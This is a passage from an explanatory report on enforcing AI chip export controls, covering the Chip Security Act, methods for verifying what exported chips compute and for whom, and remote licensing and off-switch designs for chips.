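- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another reliable organisation;
- delay-based location checks using a trusted landmark server;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that the Commerce Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips to a forbidden country.

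The company statements that the bill calls "attestations" are assurances from people, with no signature from the chip. The Secretary can rely on a US company's statements only after determining that the company verifiably certifies its continuous, secure control over the chips. An American cloud company in Johor could probably meet the bill's requirements this way without sending any signals to its chips.

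The Commerce Department would choose among the methods and could set different ones for different regions and companies. For instance, it might require delay-based checks from Malaysian distributors and accept written statements from Microsoft. Reuters may have been describing the original bill, or a requirement that Commerce could choose to impose.

The text provides that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require chipmakers to change their hardware, install a kill switch or add geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. This wording doesn't forbid such requirements, but the Secretary would need authority from elsewhere to impose them.

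#### Deadlines

If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the timetable would be roughly as follows.

| Deadline after enactment | What is due | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce's report to Congress on which methods it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Proposed regulations | September 2027 |
| One year | Final rule, and the requirement for exported chips | December 2027 |
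| Two years | First assessment of possible improvements | December 2028 |
| Two years after that assessment | Last date to require the improvements, if Commerce wants them | December 2030 |

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, finds that the main deadline doubled from 180 days in the original 2025 bill to a year in the March 2026 committee version. She also objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random or short-notice, which would let a company prepare for them. The June text doesn't fix this, though Commerce could still write surprise visits into its regulations.

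During the one-year wait, chips could still be exported without any mechanism. The main requirement also seems to apply only when someone exports or transfers a chip, so a server that arrived in Malaysia in 2026 might not be covered until its next sale or change of use. But the Secretary would gain the power to verify the ownership and location of chips already abroad.

#### Silence, records and remote use

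The March text said that the final rule "includes" a duty to report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. The June text says only that the rule "may include" such a duty, which would apply after a reasonable time for repairs. Such failures are the hardest part of electronic checking. If Commerce leaves the duty out, a company could have hundreds of chips that don't respond, and the rule wouldn't require it to tell anyone.

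The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current end user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or shipping the chips. BIS doesn't know where most of the chips are, which has been a problem since the first chip export controls, and a complete record would help. The bill wouldn't require Commerce to create the record, but Rehman wants it to be compulsory.

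The Act's main requirement covers chips that go to a forbidden country, so it wouldn't catch a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) separates checks on a chip's location from checks on its user and its use. A landmark server can help only with location. The record of end users might help with checks on the user if Commerce kept it up to date, but checking the computation itself requires different tools.

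#### Waivers

The Secretary could waive any of the requirements after consulting three other departments and giving Congress 30 days' notice. He would have to determine that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security interests. He would also have to show, with a detailed quantitative analysis, that existing export powers hadn't dealt with competing foreign chips that escape the requirements. These conditions would be hard to meet while foreign chips remain scarce, but might become easier to meet if China's Huawei began exporting large numbers of AI chips.

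### Its place in the defence bill

By 4 December 2026 the Act was close to passing. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it in the final National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. House and Senate leaders had already approved it, along with two other bills on chip exports. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

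The negotiators hadn't published the final text, but people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three bills had changed little. The article describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which matches the choice of methods in the June version. Both houses still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Late changes were also possible, as in 2025, when Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a different chip bill from that year's defence package.

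### Is chip tracking feasible?

The chip industry has mainly argued that the technology isn't ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which includes Nvidia, and other trade groups asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the SIA called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026).

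Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise when he discussed the technical details with them, responding "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm it. Foster has an interest in the bill passing, so his account alone doesn't settle the matter. But the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". The group also points to working prototypes on H100s.

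The trade groups also wanted the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test a system worldwide without first deploying it. That objection is fair, but a prototype on a few chips doesn't show how often a million chips would fail to respond for innocent reasons, and whether BIS can use the results will depend on the number of false alarms. A gradual start in a few countries, which the June text allows, would show how common false alarms are.

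The objection that these checks are infeasible is now much weaker. The June text limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, and it permits site audits, which nobody considers technically impossible. Nvidia has also since decided to require its customers to use a location tool. Unless that tool does less than Nvidia claims, an industry group whose best-known member is Nvidia can hardly argue that such tools are infeasible.

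A stronger criticism is that software checks aren't foolproof. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes that they are easier to deceive than tamper-proof mechanisms built into the hardware, which would need much more research. But it argues that they would still deter large operations, because a smuggler filling a data centre would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips. This seems right for large shipments. Someone with a handful of stolen chips would have far fewer locations to falsify, but would also gain much less computing power.

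Industry also worries that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips. ITI, a technology trade group, argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that allies are already uneasy about the privacy and security of US technology, though it considers the concerns unfounded. It particularly objected to a version of the bill that mentioned "workload verification methods", which suggested that companies might have to report what their customers compute. The June text doesn't contain that phrase. Transformer points out that a delay-based check reveals neither the chip's exact position nor the data it is processing.

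A customer may still dislike having chips that must respond to a foreign government's server every day, even if the responses reveal little. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, and Nvidia has been careful to say that they contain no tracking hardware. This concern about trust is harder to dismiss than the one about feasibility, because better engineering wouldn't remove it. But it also applies to Nvidia's own requirement, which foreign neoclouds will face whether or not Congress passes the Act.

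## Checks on what the hardware computes and for whom

A chip's signed reply can show that it is in Johor, but not what it computes there. Suppose the operator of 800 H100s reports that its machines spent November training a fraud-detection model for a Singapore bank. Checking this report involves three separate questions:

- correctness, or whether the machines carried out the declared computation;
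- completeness, or whether they computed anything else;
- the beneficiary, meaning whoever gained from the work.

Proof that a declared computation was done correctly doesn't show what else the hardware computed or who wanted the result. An operator could train a bank's model exactly as declared and use spare capacity to train a chatbot for a company in Shenzhen. The bank could also pass the finished model to someone else.

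A shipper usually cares more about whether all the work is accounted for and who benefits from it than about correctness, because its terms mostly forbid certain work and certain customers. But the best mathematical tools are for checking correctness.

### Checking a computation without repeating it

In verifiable delegation, an untrusted computer does the work and proves to a much weaker computer, the checker, that the result is right. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum gave a general method in *Delegating Computation* (2008). It treats a computation as layers of additions and multiplications that lead from the input to the result. The untrusted computer sends the result, and the checker sends random challenges that reduce the claim about the result to a claim about the layer below, and so on down to the input. The checker has the input, so it can test the last claim itself, and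 a wrong result almost always makes that claim false. The checker's work depends mainly on the size of the input and the number of layers, and hardly at all on the number of operations in each layer.

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simpler test that covers only the multiplication of matrices (grids of numbers). This operation makes up most of the arithmetic in AI. Suppose the operator claims that C is the product of A and B, and all three matrices have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns.

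1. The checker picks a random list, r, of 10,000 zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r.
4. It compares the two answers. If they differ, C is wrong.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes far less work than multiplying two matrices:

Computing the product: 2 × 10,000³ = 2 trillion operations

One check: 3 × 2 × 10,000² = 600 million operations

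Twenty checks: 12 billion operations

A wrong C can pass a check by luck. If a single number in the seventh column of C is wrong, the check multiplies the error by the seventh entry of r. The error disappears if that entry is 0 and shows up if it is 1, so the check misses it half the time. More errors can't raise the chance of a miss above half. The chance that twenty checks, each with a new random list r, all miss a wrong C is therefore at most (1/2)²⁰, or about one in 1,050,000. The twenty checks together take 0.6% of the work of computing the product.

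AI chips round their results, so a practical test of a matrix multiplication has to accept small differences, which could hide small errors. The checker also needs both input matrices and the result, which may contain trade secrets. And the test can't detect whether the operator multiplied other matrices that day.

Zero-knowledge proofs deal with the secrecy problem by proving that a result is correct without revealing the private data behind it, but they are extremely slow for large AI models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes one pass for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days of preparation and 19 days of proving.

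### Running a sample of the work again

Repeating a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results takes much less computation. If honest runs always gave identical results, any difference would reveal a problem. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that works this way, and explains that a single bit of random variation would make it impossible to tell honest disagreement from cheating.

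AI models often give different outputs when run again on the same input. Chips round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even with a setting that always picks the most likely next token.

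One solution is to remove the variation. The system in *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens quickly, repeats the calculation in a fixed order, and releases the tokens only if the two versions agree.

Karvonen and colleagues allow for the variation instead. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the provider and the checker first agree on a seed, the number that determines the random choices. The checker then feeds the provider's finished answer through its own copy of the model and measures how far each token is from the one the copy would have chosen. In tests on three models, with about a million tokens per configuration, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method needed only 300 tokens to reliably detect a provider that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and a slight change in how randomly the largest model chose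 its words was hard to detect when the provider and checker used different types of GPU.

The provider does no extra computing, and the checker can often process a finished answer three to five times as fast as the provider generated it. But the checker needs the model and the customer's text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, though they concede this would be hard to arrange.

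Repeating work also tests only the jobs the operator lists. As with missing chips, if 1% of the listed jobs are false, repeating 300 random ones gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the operator leaves a job off the list, repeating every listed job won't reveal it.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for all of the hardware's time, so that records are complete as well as correct. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, and inspectors verify the entries. The operator must then show that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a forbidden job.

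In a 30-day month, 800 H100s provide 576,000 chip-hours. If verified jobs account for 500,000, the remaining 76,000 (13%) might be ordinary idle time. But H100s running for those hours at 40% of peak speed could perform about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on more than two trillion tokens.

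An operator can also exaggerate how long a declared job took. If it lists 100,000 chip-hours for a job that needed 70,000, it has hidden 30,000. Inspectors could discover this by repeating part of the job and timing it. Checks on correctness therefore help inspectors check completeness when they also have evidence about how the hardware spent the rest of its time. The table compares the possible sources of evidence.

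| Method | What it measures | Whom or what the shipper must trust | What stays private | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's logs | Accounts, chips used, hours and data volumes | The operator | Tenants' data and code | Jobs the operator leaves out |
| Counters on the chip | Power, temperature, memory use and activity | The software that reads them, or tamper-resistant hardware | Data, code and model weights | Disguised training and forged readings |
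| External power meters | Current or power | The meter and whoever guards it | Data, code and model weights | Work that draws power much as the declared work does |
| Network measurements or limits | How much data chips exchange | Whoever controls the cables and switches | The content of the traffic | Training within one small group of chips |
| Attested software | Which program a chip has loaded | The chipmaker and the chip's secret keys | Potentially data and model weights | Forbidden uses of an approved program, and chips outside the scheme |
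| Repeating sampled work | Whether declared results are right | The checker, to keep secrets | Little from the checker | Undeclared jobs |
| Saved training checkpoints | Whether the declared training produced the model | The firmware that keeps the records, and the checker | Parts the checker doesn't repeat | Hidden training on chips that nobody samples |

### Logs and counters

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods by readiness and classes operators' billing records as usable now. These records are fairly good evidence about tenants because operators want to charge for every hour of use. But an operator helping a forbidden tenant can keep a second set of books, and one provider's records don't show what a customer does elsewhere.

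Readings from the chip can show whether a tenant's description of its work is plausible. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia's chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and taught a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, to recognise training. It was 98.2% accurate overall and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. Reading the counters didn't measurably slow the chips, whereas they report that monitoring with a detailed profiling tool adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

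Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to fool their classifier with 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference (the use of a trained model) or imitating cryptocurrency mining. When the classifier hadn't been trained on a type of disguise, its accuracy on the hardest disguised work fell to between 43% and 87%.

These results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when an operator monitors a tenant, because the tenant doesn't control the software that collects the readings. But an operator under suspicion could replace them with old readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that monitoring the operator would require hardware that prevents this.

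### A probe on the power cable

An external sensor doesn't depend on the operator's software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Training is easiest to recognise at the end of each step, when the chip's power draw briefly dips as it updates the model's weights.

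They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested each disguise with a classifier trained only on the other three. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise involved training only a small set of added weights, which shortens the update, and running decoy inference before and after it. The classifier caught this one 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% after the researchers added a rule to detect the dip. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so an operator that used them would waste much of the computing power it was trying to hide.

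*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor trained only to recognise the declared work, which was idling and two stages of inference, rather than to recognise forbidden work. Anything else set off an alarm. The experiment used 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings from one H200. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

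That is a low rate for one chip, but 35,000 chips at that rate would raise about 4,000 false alarms an hour. The rate for busy chips is also uncertain. Less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours was inference, and although no false alarms occurred in that time, the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a harmless software update. Kimpson used a single small model, whereas a commercial operator would have to declare and record many kinds of work.

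This method depends on an honest recording of the declared work, made on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It also raised no alarm during declared work, so an inspector would have had no sign of a fault. Ordinary training still triggered the alarm, so a test with known training might not have revealed the problem. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

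### How much a power meter can rule out

These monitors identify types of work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) instead asked how much computation could be hidden from a perfectly accurate power meter. The amount of computation is hard to infer from power draw because the energy needed for one operation depends on the number format and even on the numbers themselves. On Nvidia's A100, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 25 across the operations they measured.

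Suppose an operator declares 16-bit work. An honest run could use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, so an auditor has to accept 2.19. A dishonest operator can do the work at 1.10 and spend the energy it saves on hidden 8-bit operations, at 0.51 picojoules each. Let h be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. Two limits apply to the hidden work, measured as a multiple of that capacity:

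Energy limit: h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

Time limit: 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about a chip's idle power, and the 2 accounts for the chip doing 8-bit operations twice as fast. The operator has to stay within both limits and has the most room when h is 0.42, where each limit is about 1.16. At worst, then, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to about 116% of everything the chip could have done in the declared format.

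It's possible that no real schedule reaches that ceiling, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed one that hid at least 41%. The ceiling falls to 5.9% if the auditor has much more information and can, for example, repeat the declared work under the same conditions. At a site with 35,000 chips, 5.9% is still the capacity of about 2,000 chips. The calculation also assumes that the declared work really ran, which an auditor can't confirm with a power meter.

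Putting a probe on every chip at a large site would take a lot of equipment, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied a single meter for the whole building in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall in a rhythm. The paper's method follows this rhythm even as it drifts.

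In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the work per step defeated it, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise also took 93–267% more computing power to produce an equally good model.

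A real building might not give the same results. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm. The main training run in the simulation also accounted for 90% of the peak computing load, so the results are weak evidence about detecting a forbidden tenant that uses a tenth of a site.

### Limiting the network

Chips training a model together exchange far more data than inference sends to customers. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of chips (128, for example), with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside.

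If the outside connection carries one megabyte a second, it could deliver about 250,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, which is plenty for inference. But a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending one full set of updates for it would take about 39 hours, and training requires many thousands of such sets.

Using network limits to prevent training remains a proposal. Under such limits, a group of 128 chips could still train a smaller model on its own, and developers are learning to train with less communication between chips. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

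### Attested software and saved checkpoints

A chip's signed statement could also cover the program the chip runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would report how much computing a training run used, which data it used and how the chips were connected, without revealing the model. The paper lists physical tampering and leaks of trade secrets among the unsolved problems.

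Some of the technology for these checks exists. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode that keeps a customer's work hidden even from the machine's owner and can prove which software it has loaded. But according to Ansari, this protection doesn't yet extend to work spread across many chips, and training a leading model takes thousands. The proof also wouldn't show what is being trained or for whom, because the same approved program can train a fraud detector for a bank or a chatbot for a forbidden customer.

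In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a more complete scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which influenced much of the later research. Firmware on each chip would regularly record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. A developer would save copies of its model, called checkpoints, during training and give inspectors a record of how it got from each checkpoint to the next. The inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to test the record. They would also check that fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched declared training runs.

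The fingerprints make this a test of whether the declarations are complete, because a chip used for hidden training would have a fingerprint that matched no declared run. If 1,000 of a site's 35,000 chips took part in hidden training, a random sample of about 105 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The test assumes that nobody has tampered with the firmware and that the training lasted long enough for the chip to record it. Inspectors would also need access to checkpoints and training data, perhaps on a computer that both sides trust. Ansari concludes that such methods still need research before anyone can use them.

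### Who gained from the work?

Two customers who train the same model produce the same power readings, so evidence of who benefits has to come from documents and people. Operators can run "know your customer" checks, a term from banking, to find out who a tenant is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and why it wants the computing power. US export rules already push operators to ask some of these questions.

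Ownership can be hard to establish even from accurate documents. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Hong Kong company, which owns 60% of a tenant in Singapore. The Shenzhen company's indirect stake in the tenant is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. A form would miss this control if its only question were whether anyone in China has a stake above 50%, or if it covered only the tenant's direct owner.

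Intermediaries further weaken the evidence. A data centre may rent machines to a cloud company, which rents them to a software firm, which trains a model for a client. If each company checks only its own customer, the data centre learns nothing about the client, however carefully it checks the cloud company. For example, a data centre that recorded only Megaspeed as its customer would have missed Alibaba.

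A tenant can also divide its work among providers. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s from each of two unrelated operators, each operator sees a customer well below the American threshold of 758. Ansari describes Egan and Heim's proposal that providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. To catch a divided job, the providers would also have to share their counts and recognise that two customers with different names were acting for the same company.

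The beneficiary of a computation may change after it ends. A genuine Singapore company could train a model, pass every identity check, and sell a copy to a forbidden customer a month later. A 140-gigabyte model fits on a large memory stick, and the data centre's records would not show the sale.

Evidence about what the chips are being used for can expose some false identities. If a small accounting firm rents 800 chips and trains a model continuously for six weeks, its stated purpose is hard to believe. The operator can then ask who is paying and who will receive the model. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Staff may know about a hidden client who does not appear in any document.

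### When the recipient cooperates and when it does not

If the operator cooperates, the main suspects are its tenants, and the cheapest methods work reasonably well. The operator can compare identity documents with its logs and use the chips' counters to check whether the work fits the tenant's description. A classifier that flags 3% of legitimate work is accurate enough to decide whom to question, but not to disconnect tenants automatically. In April 2026, Ansari judged this kind of monitoring ready for use with cooperative providers, but found no systematic tests against tenants who try to evade it. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June, and their weaker results on disguised work suggest that a determined tenant could still evade detection.

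A suspected operator controls what its logs and counters show, so the shipper needs evidence from equipment the operator can't alter, such as a guarded power meter. But the operator has to let someone install that equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that their probe would require physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. An operator that refuses access can therefore defeat these methods as easily as those that rely on its own logs and counters.

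An operator could also appear to cooperate by admitting the inspectors and answering correctly about every declared job, then secretly train a model while they record its normal work. A well-resourced state could also tamper with the chips. Scher and Thiergart, who consider that kind of opponent, doubted in 2024 that power readings alone would be enough to classify the work. The 2026 experiments are more encouraging, but the researchers tested disguises they had designed themselves, mostly on one chip at a time.

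A dishonest operator can most easily falsify evidence about the beneficiary, because it can put a false name on a contract and the shipper can't detect this from hardware readings. The shipper then has to rely on sources outside the operator's control, such as bank records, foreign company registers and employees who are willing to talk.

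## Ways to respond to a breach, and the recipient's objections

Suppose an employee of a data centre in Johor gives the shipper documents showing that 800 of the chips there are training a model for a forbidden customer. The shipper could stop selling to the data centre, withhold parts and software updates, withdraw any staff who help run it, or go to court. If the chips needed a regularly renewed licence to work, the shipper could also refuse to renew it. The table compares how these responses would usually work.

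| Response | Speed | Reversible? | Harm to innocent tenants | Effect on hardware already delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending future sales | Immediate for unshipped orders, but the recipient may not feel it for a year or more | Yes | Little at first, then a shortage of new machines | None |
| Withholding parts and updates | Months or years | Mostly | Grows as machines fail and security flaws stay open | Gradual decline |
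| Withdrawing the operator | Hours for accounts, days or weeks for staff | Yes, if the recipient lets the operator return | Severe if the whole site stops | Strong until the recipient finds another operator |
| Legal penalties | Often years | Fines and blacklistings, yes; prison terms, only in part | Little, unless the operator goes bankrupt | None directly |
| Refusing to renew a chip's licence | As long as the current licence lasts, perhaps days | Yes, with a new licence | Severe for a whole site, slight for selected chips | Strong, but only on chips that need a licence |

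### Responses available today

Ending sales is the easiest response because the shipper needs nobody's cooperation, but the 800 chips can still finish training the model. The threat to end sales is stronger if the recipient will soon need more chips, so a shipper that delivers in small batches keeps more leverage. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia plans to limit the types and quantities of chips sent to foreign countries. In July 2026, by contrast, the US government let G42 buy chips without a licence until April 2027.

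Withholding parts affects machines that are already running, but slowly, because a server works until something breaks and the operator can then take parts from another server. Software gives the shipper a little more leverage. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) report in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that companies need a paid licence for commercial use of NeMo, Nvidia's tools for building and running AI models. Prices start at $4,500 per chip per year, or $3.6 million a year for 800 chips. But an operator that has already broken its promises about tenants might also run unlicensed software.

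An operator that sides with the shipper can respond more precisely, by closing a single tenant's account. Yew and colleagues cite Microsoft, which ended an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service in 2025. Withdrawing the operator would hurt every tenant. The recipient would also still have the machines and could hire engineers to reset the passwords, much as Russian airlines kept flying leased aircraft after the lessors ended the leases.

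If the recipient's government cooperates, it can have the machines unplugged. Scher and Thiergart warn that cutting power to a whole data centre would harm people who use it for ordinary computing, and recommend keeping AI chips in separate buildings. Staff could instead unplug only certain servers while inspectors watch by camera.

Legal penalties can punish people and take their money, but they don't stop the hardware from running. In November 2025, US prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Such cases may deter other smugglers, but a defendant who stays in China may never face trial. Penalties are also slow. For example, BIS took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed.

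### Chips that stop without a renewed licence

None of these responses can quickly stop a delivered chip if the party holding it refuses to cooperate. Researchers have therefore proposed chips that need an operating licence, a cryptographic key unrelated to an export licence. O'Gara and colleagues compare it to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. After completing that amount, the chip shuts down or slows down until the operator obtains another licence.

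*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip's owner controls which signals reach it and could block an "off" command. A chip that stops by default unless it has a current licence avoids this problem, because there is no command to block. The chip doesn't need an internet connection to receive the licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that someone could bring it on a storage device.

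Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls something essential, such as where data goes next, and works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block has an allowance of zero and won't let its part of the chip work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever issues licences.
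3. If the issuer approves, it signs the number with a secret key. This signed number is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops its part of the chip again at zero.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. To run the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

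Petrie suggests a licence could last for days, which would give an honest operator time to fix a broken connection. Shorter licences would let the shipper respond faster but make accidental shutdowns more likely. A chip's allowance also returns to zero whenever it loses power, so a data centre would need new licences after every power cut. A thief who copied the issuer's key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to use the key together.

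This design is for future chips. Ansari says hardware off-switches still need research and development, and chipmakers would then need years to build the new chips and replace the old ones. Licensing through firmware could come sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support it within a year if they have certain fairly common security features, though it would be more vulnerable to physical tampering than a hardware off-switch. But owners of chips already delivered would have to install the new firmware, and they have little reason to do so unless they get something in return.

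Shutting down a chip completely may also be excessive. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that many threats don't require it and that it would disrupt other work on the same system. The paper proposes hardware that can slow AI work by degrees, and notes that most proposals for hardware enforcement are still policy ideas that nobody could yet build.

The Chip Security Act would help locate diverted chips but not disable them. According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with each chip checking its licence before it connects. *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware, May 2025) had already reported that he hoped to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which it described as much harder technically than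 locating a chip.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Unlike an operating licence, which only controls whether a chip runs, a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, could also control what it runs. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the AI chip is in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which handles everything that goes in or out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate system erases the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip. Nobody can trigger this system remotely.

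Like other proposed hardware, the guarantee processor could report on a training run without revealing the model. Its firmware can also enforce rules, for example by blocking large training runs unless the operator has a current licence. Each firmware version would expire after perhaps three months, so an operator couldn't avoid a new rule by ignoring updates.

With such chips in Johor, the shipper could stop all large training runs there while a hospital continued to use its finished model. But the shipper would need the employee's documents to know that anything was wrong, because the hardware can't identify the beneficiary. Petrie and colleagues concede that it also can't detect what people do with the results. If a customer searches a computer system for security flaws, the chip can't determine whether the customer means to repair them or exploit them.

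FlexHEGs are at an early stage. When Petrie and colleagues published the design in April 2025, they were confident that some version was feasible but expected the physical security and verification methods to take several years to develop. They suggest that early versions could combine security features already on AI chips with locks, seals and cameras. They designed flexHEGs for a future in which AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that many readers will find the idea excessive for today's problems.

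### The kill-switch dispute

In the summer of 2025, the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier export rules. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor (a hidden way in), according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. *Nvidia warns of disaster* reports that the regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely.

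Nvidia replied a week later with a blog post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, chief security officer David Reber wrote that the company's chips have none of these and never should. He pointed out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar use the chips. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car that the dealer could brake remotely if the dealer disapproved of the driver.

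Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and users lost confidence in its security because of this access.

Nvidia is in the best position to know what its chips contain, but it has a financial interest in saying they are safe, and a buyer can't easily check. Aarne and Petrie explain in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that a subtle weakness can be very hard to find in a finished design, and they mention long-standing speculation that the NSA weakened two US encryption standards. The Chinese regulator's suspicion was therefore reasonable even if its claim was false.

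Nvidia's argument is strongest against a secret switch controlled by one party. An operating licence avoids both problems if the buyer knows about it before ordering and several parties share control of its key. But the licence would still let outsiders stop a hospital's computers, and attackers would still have a reason to try to obtain the key.

The dispute has made milder measures harder to introduce. TRT World reports that China's regulator also asked Nvidia whether location-checking features could give the United States a backdoor into secure systems. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that some American experts worried a tracking requirement would lead to more intrusive controls. Foster's plan for a licensing bill suggests this worry was justified.

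### When the threat of a response deters a breach

A response can prevent a breach if the recipient expects to lose more than it would gain. A breach is deterred only if:

gain from the breach < chance of detection × chance that the shipper acts × loss imposed

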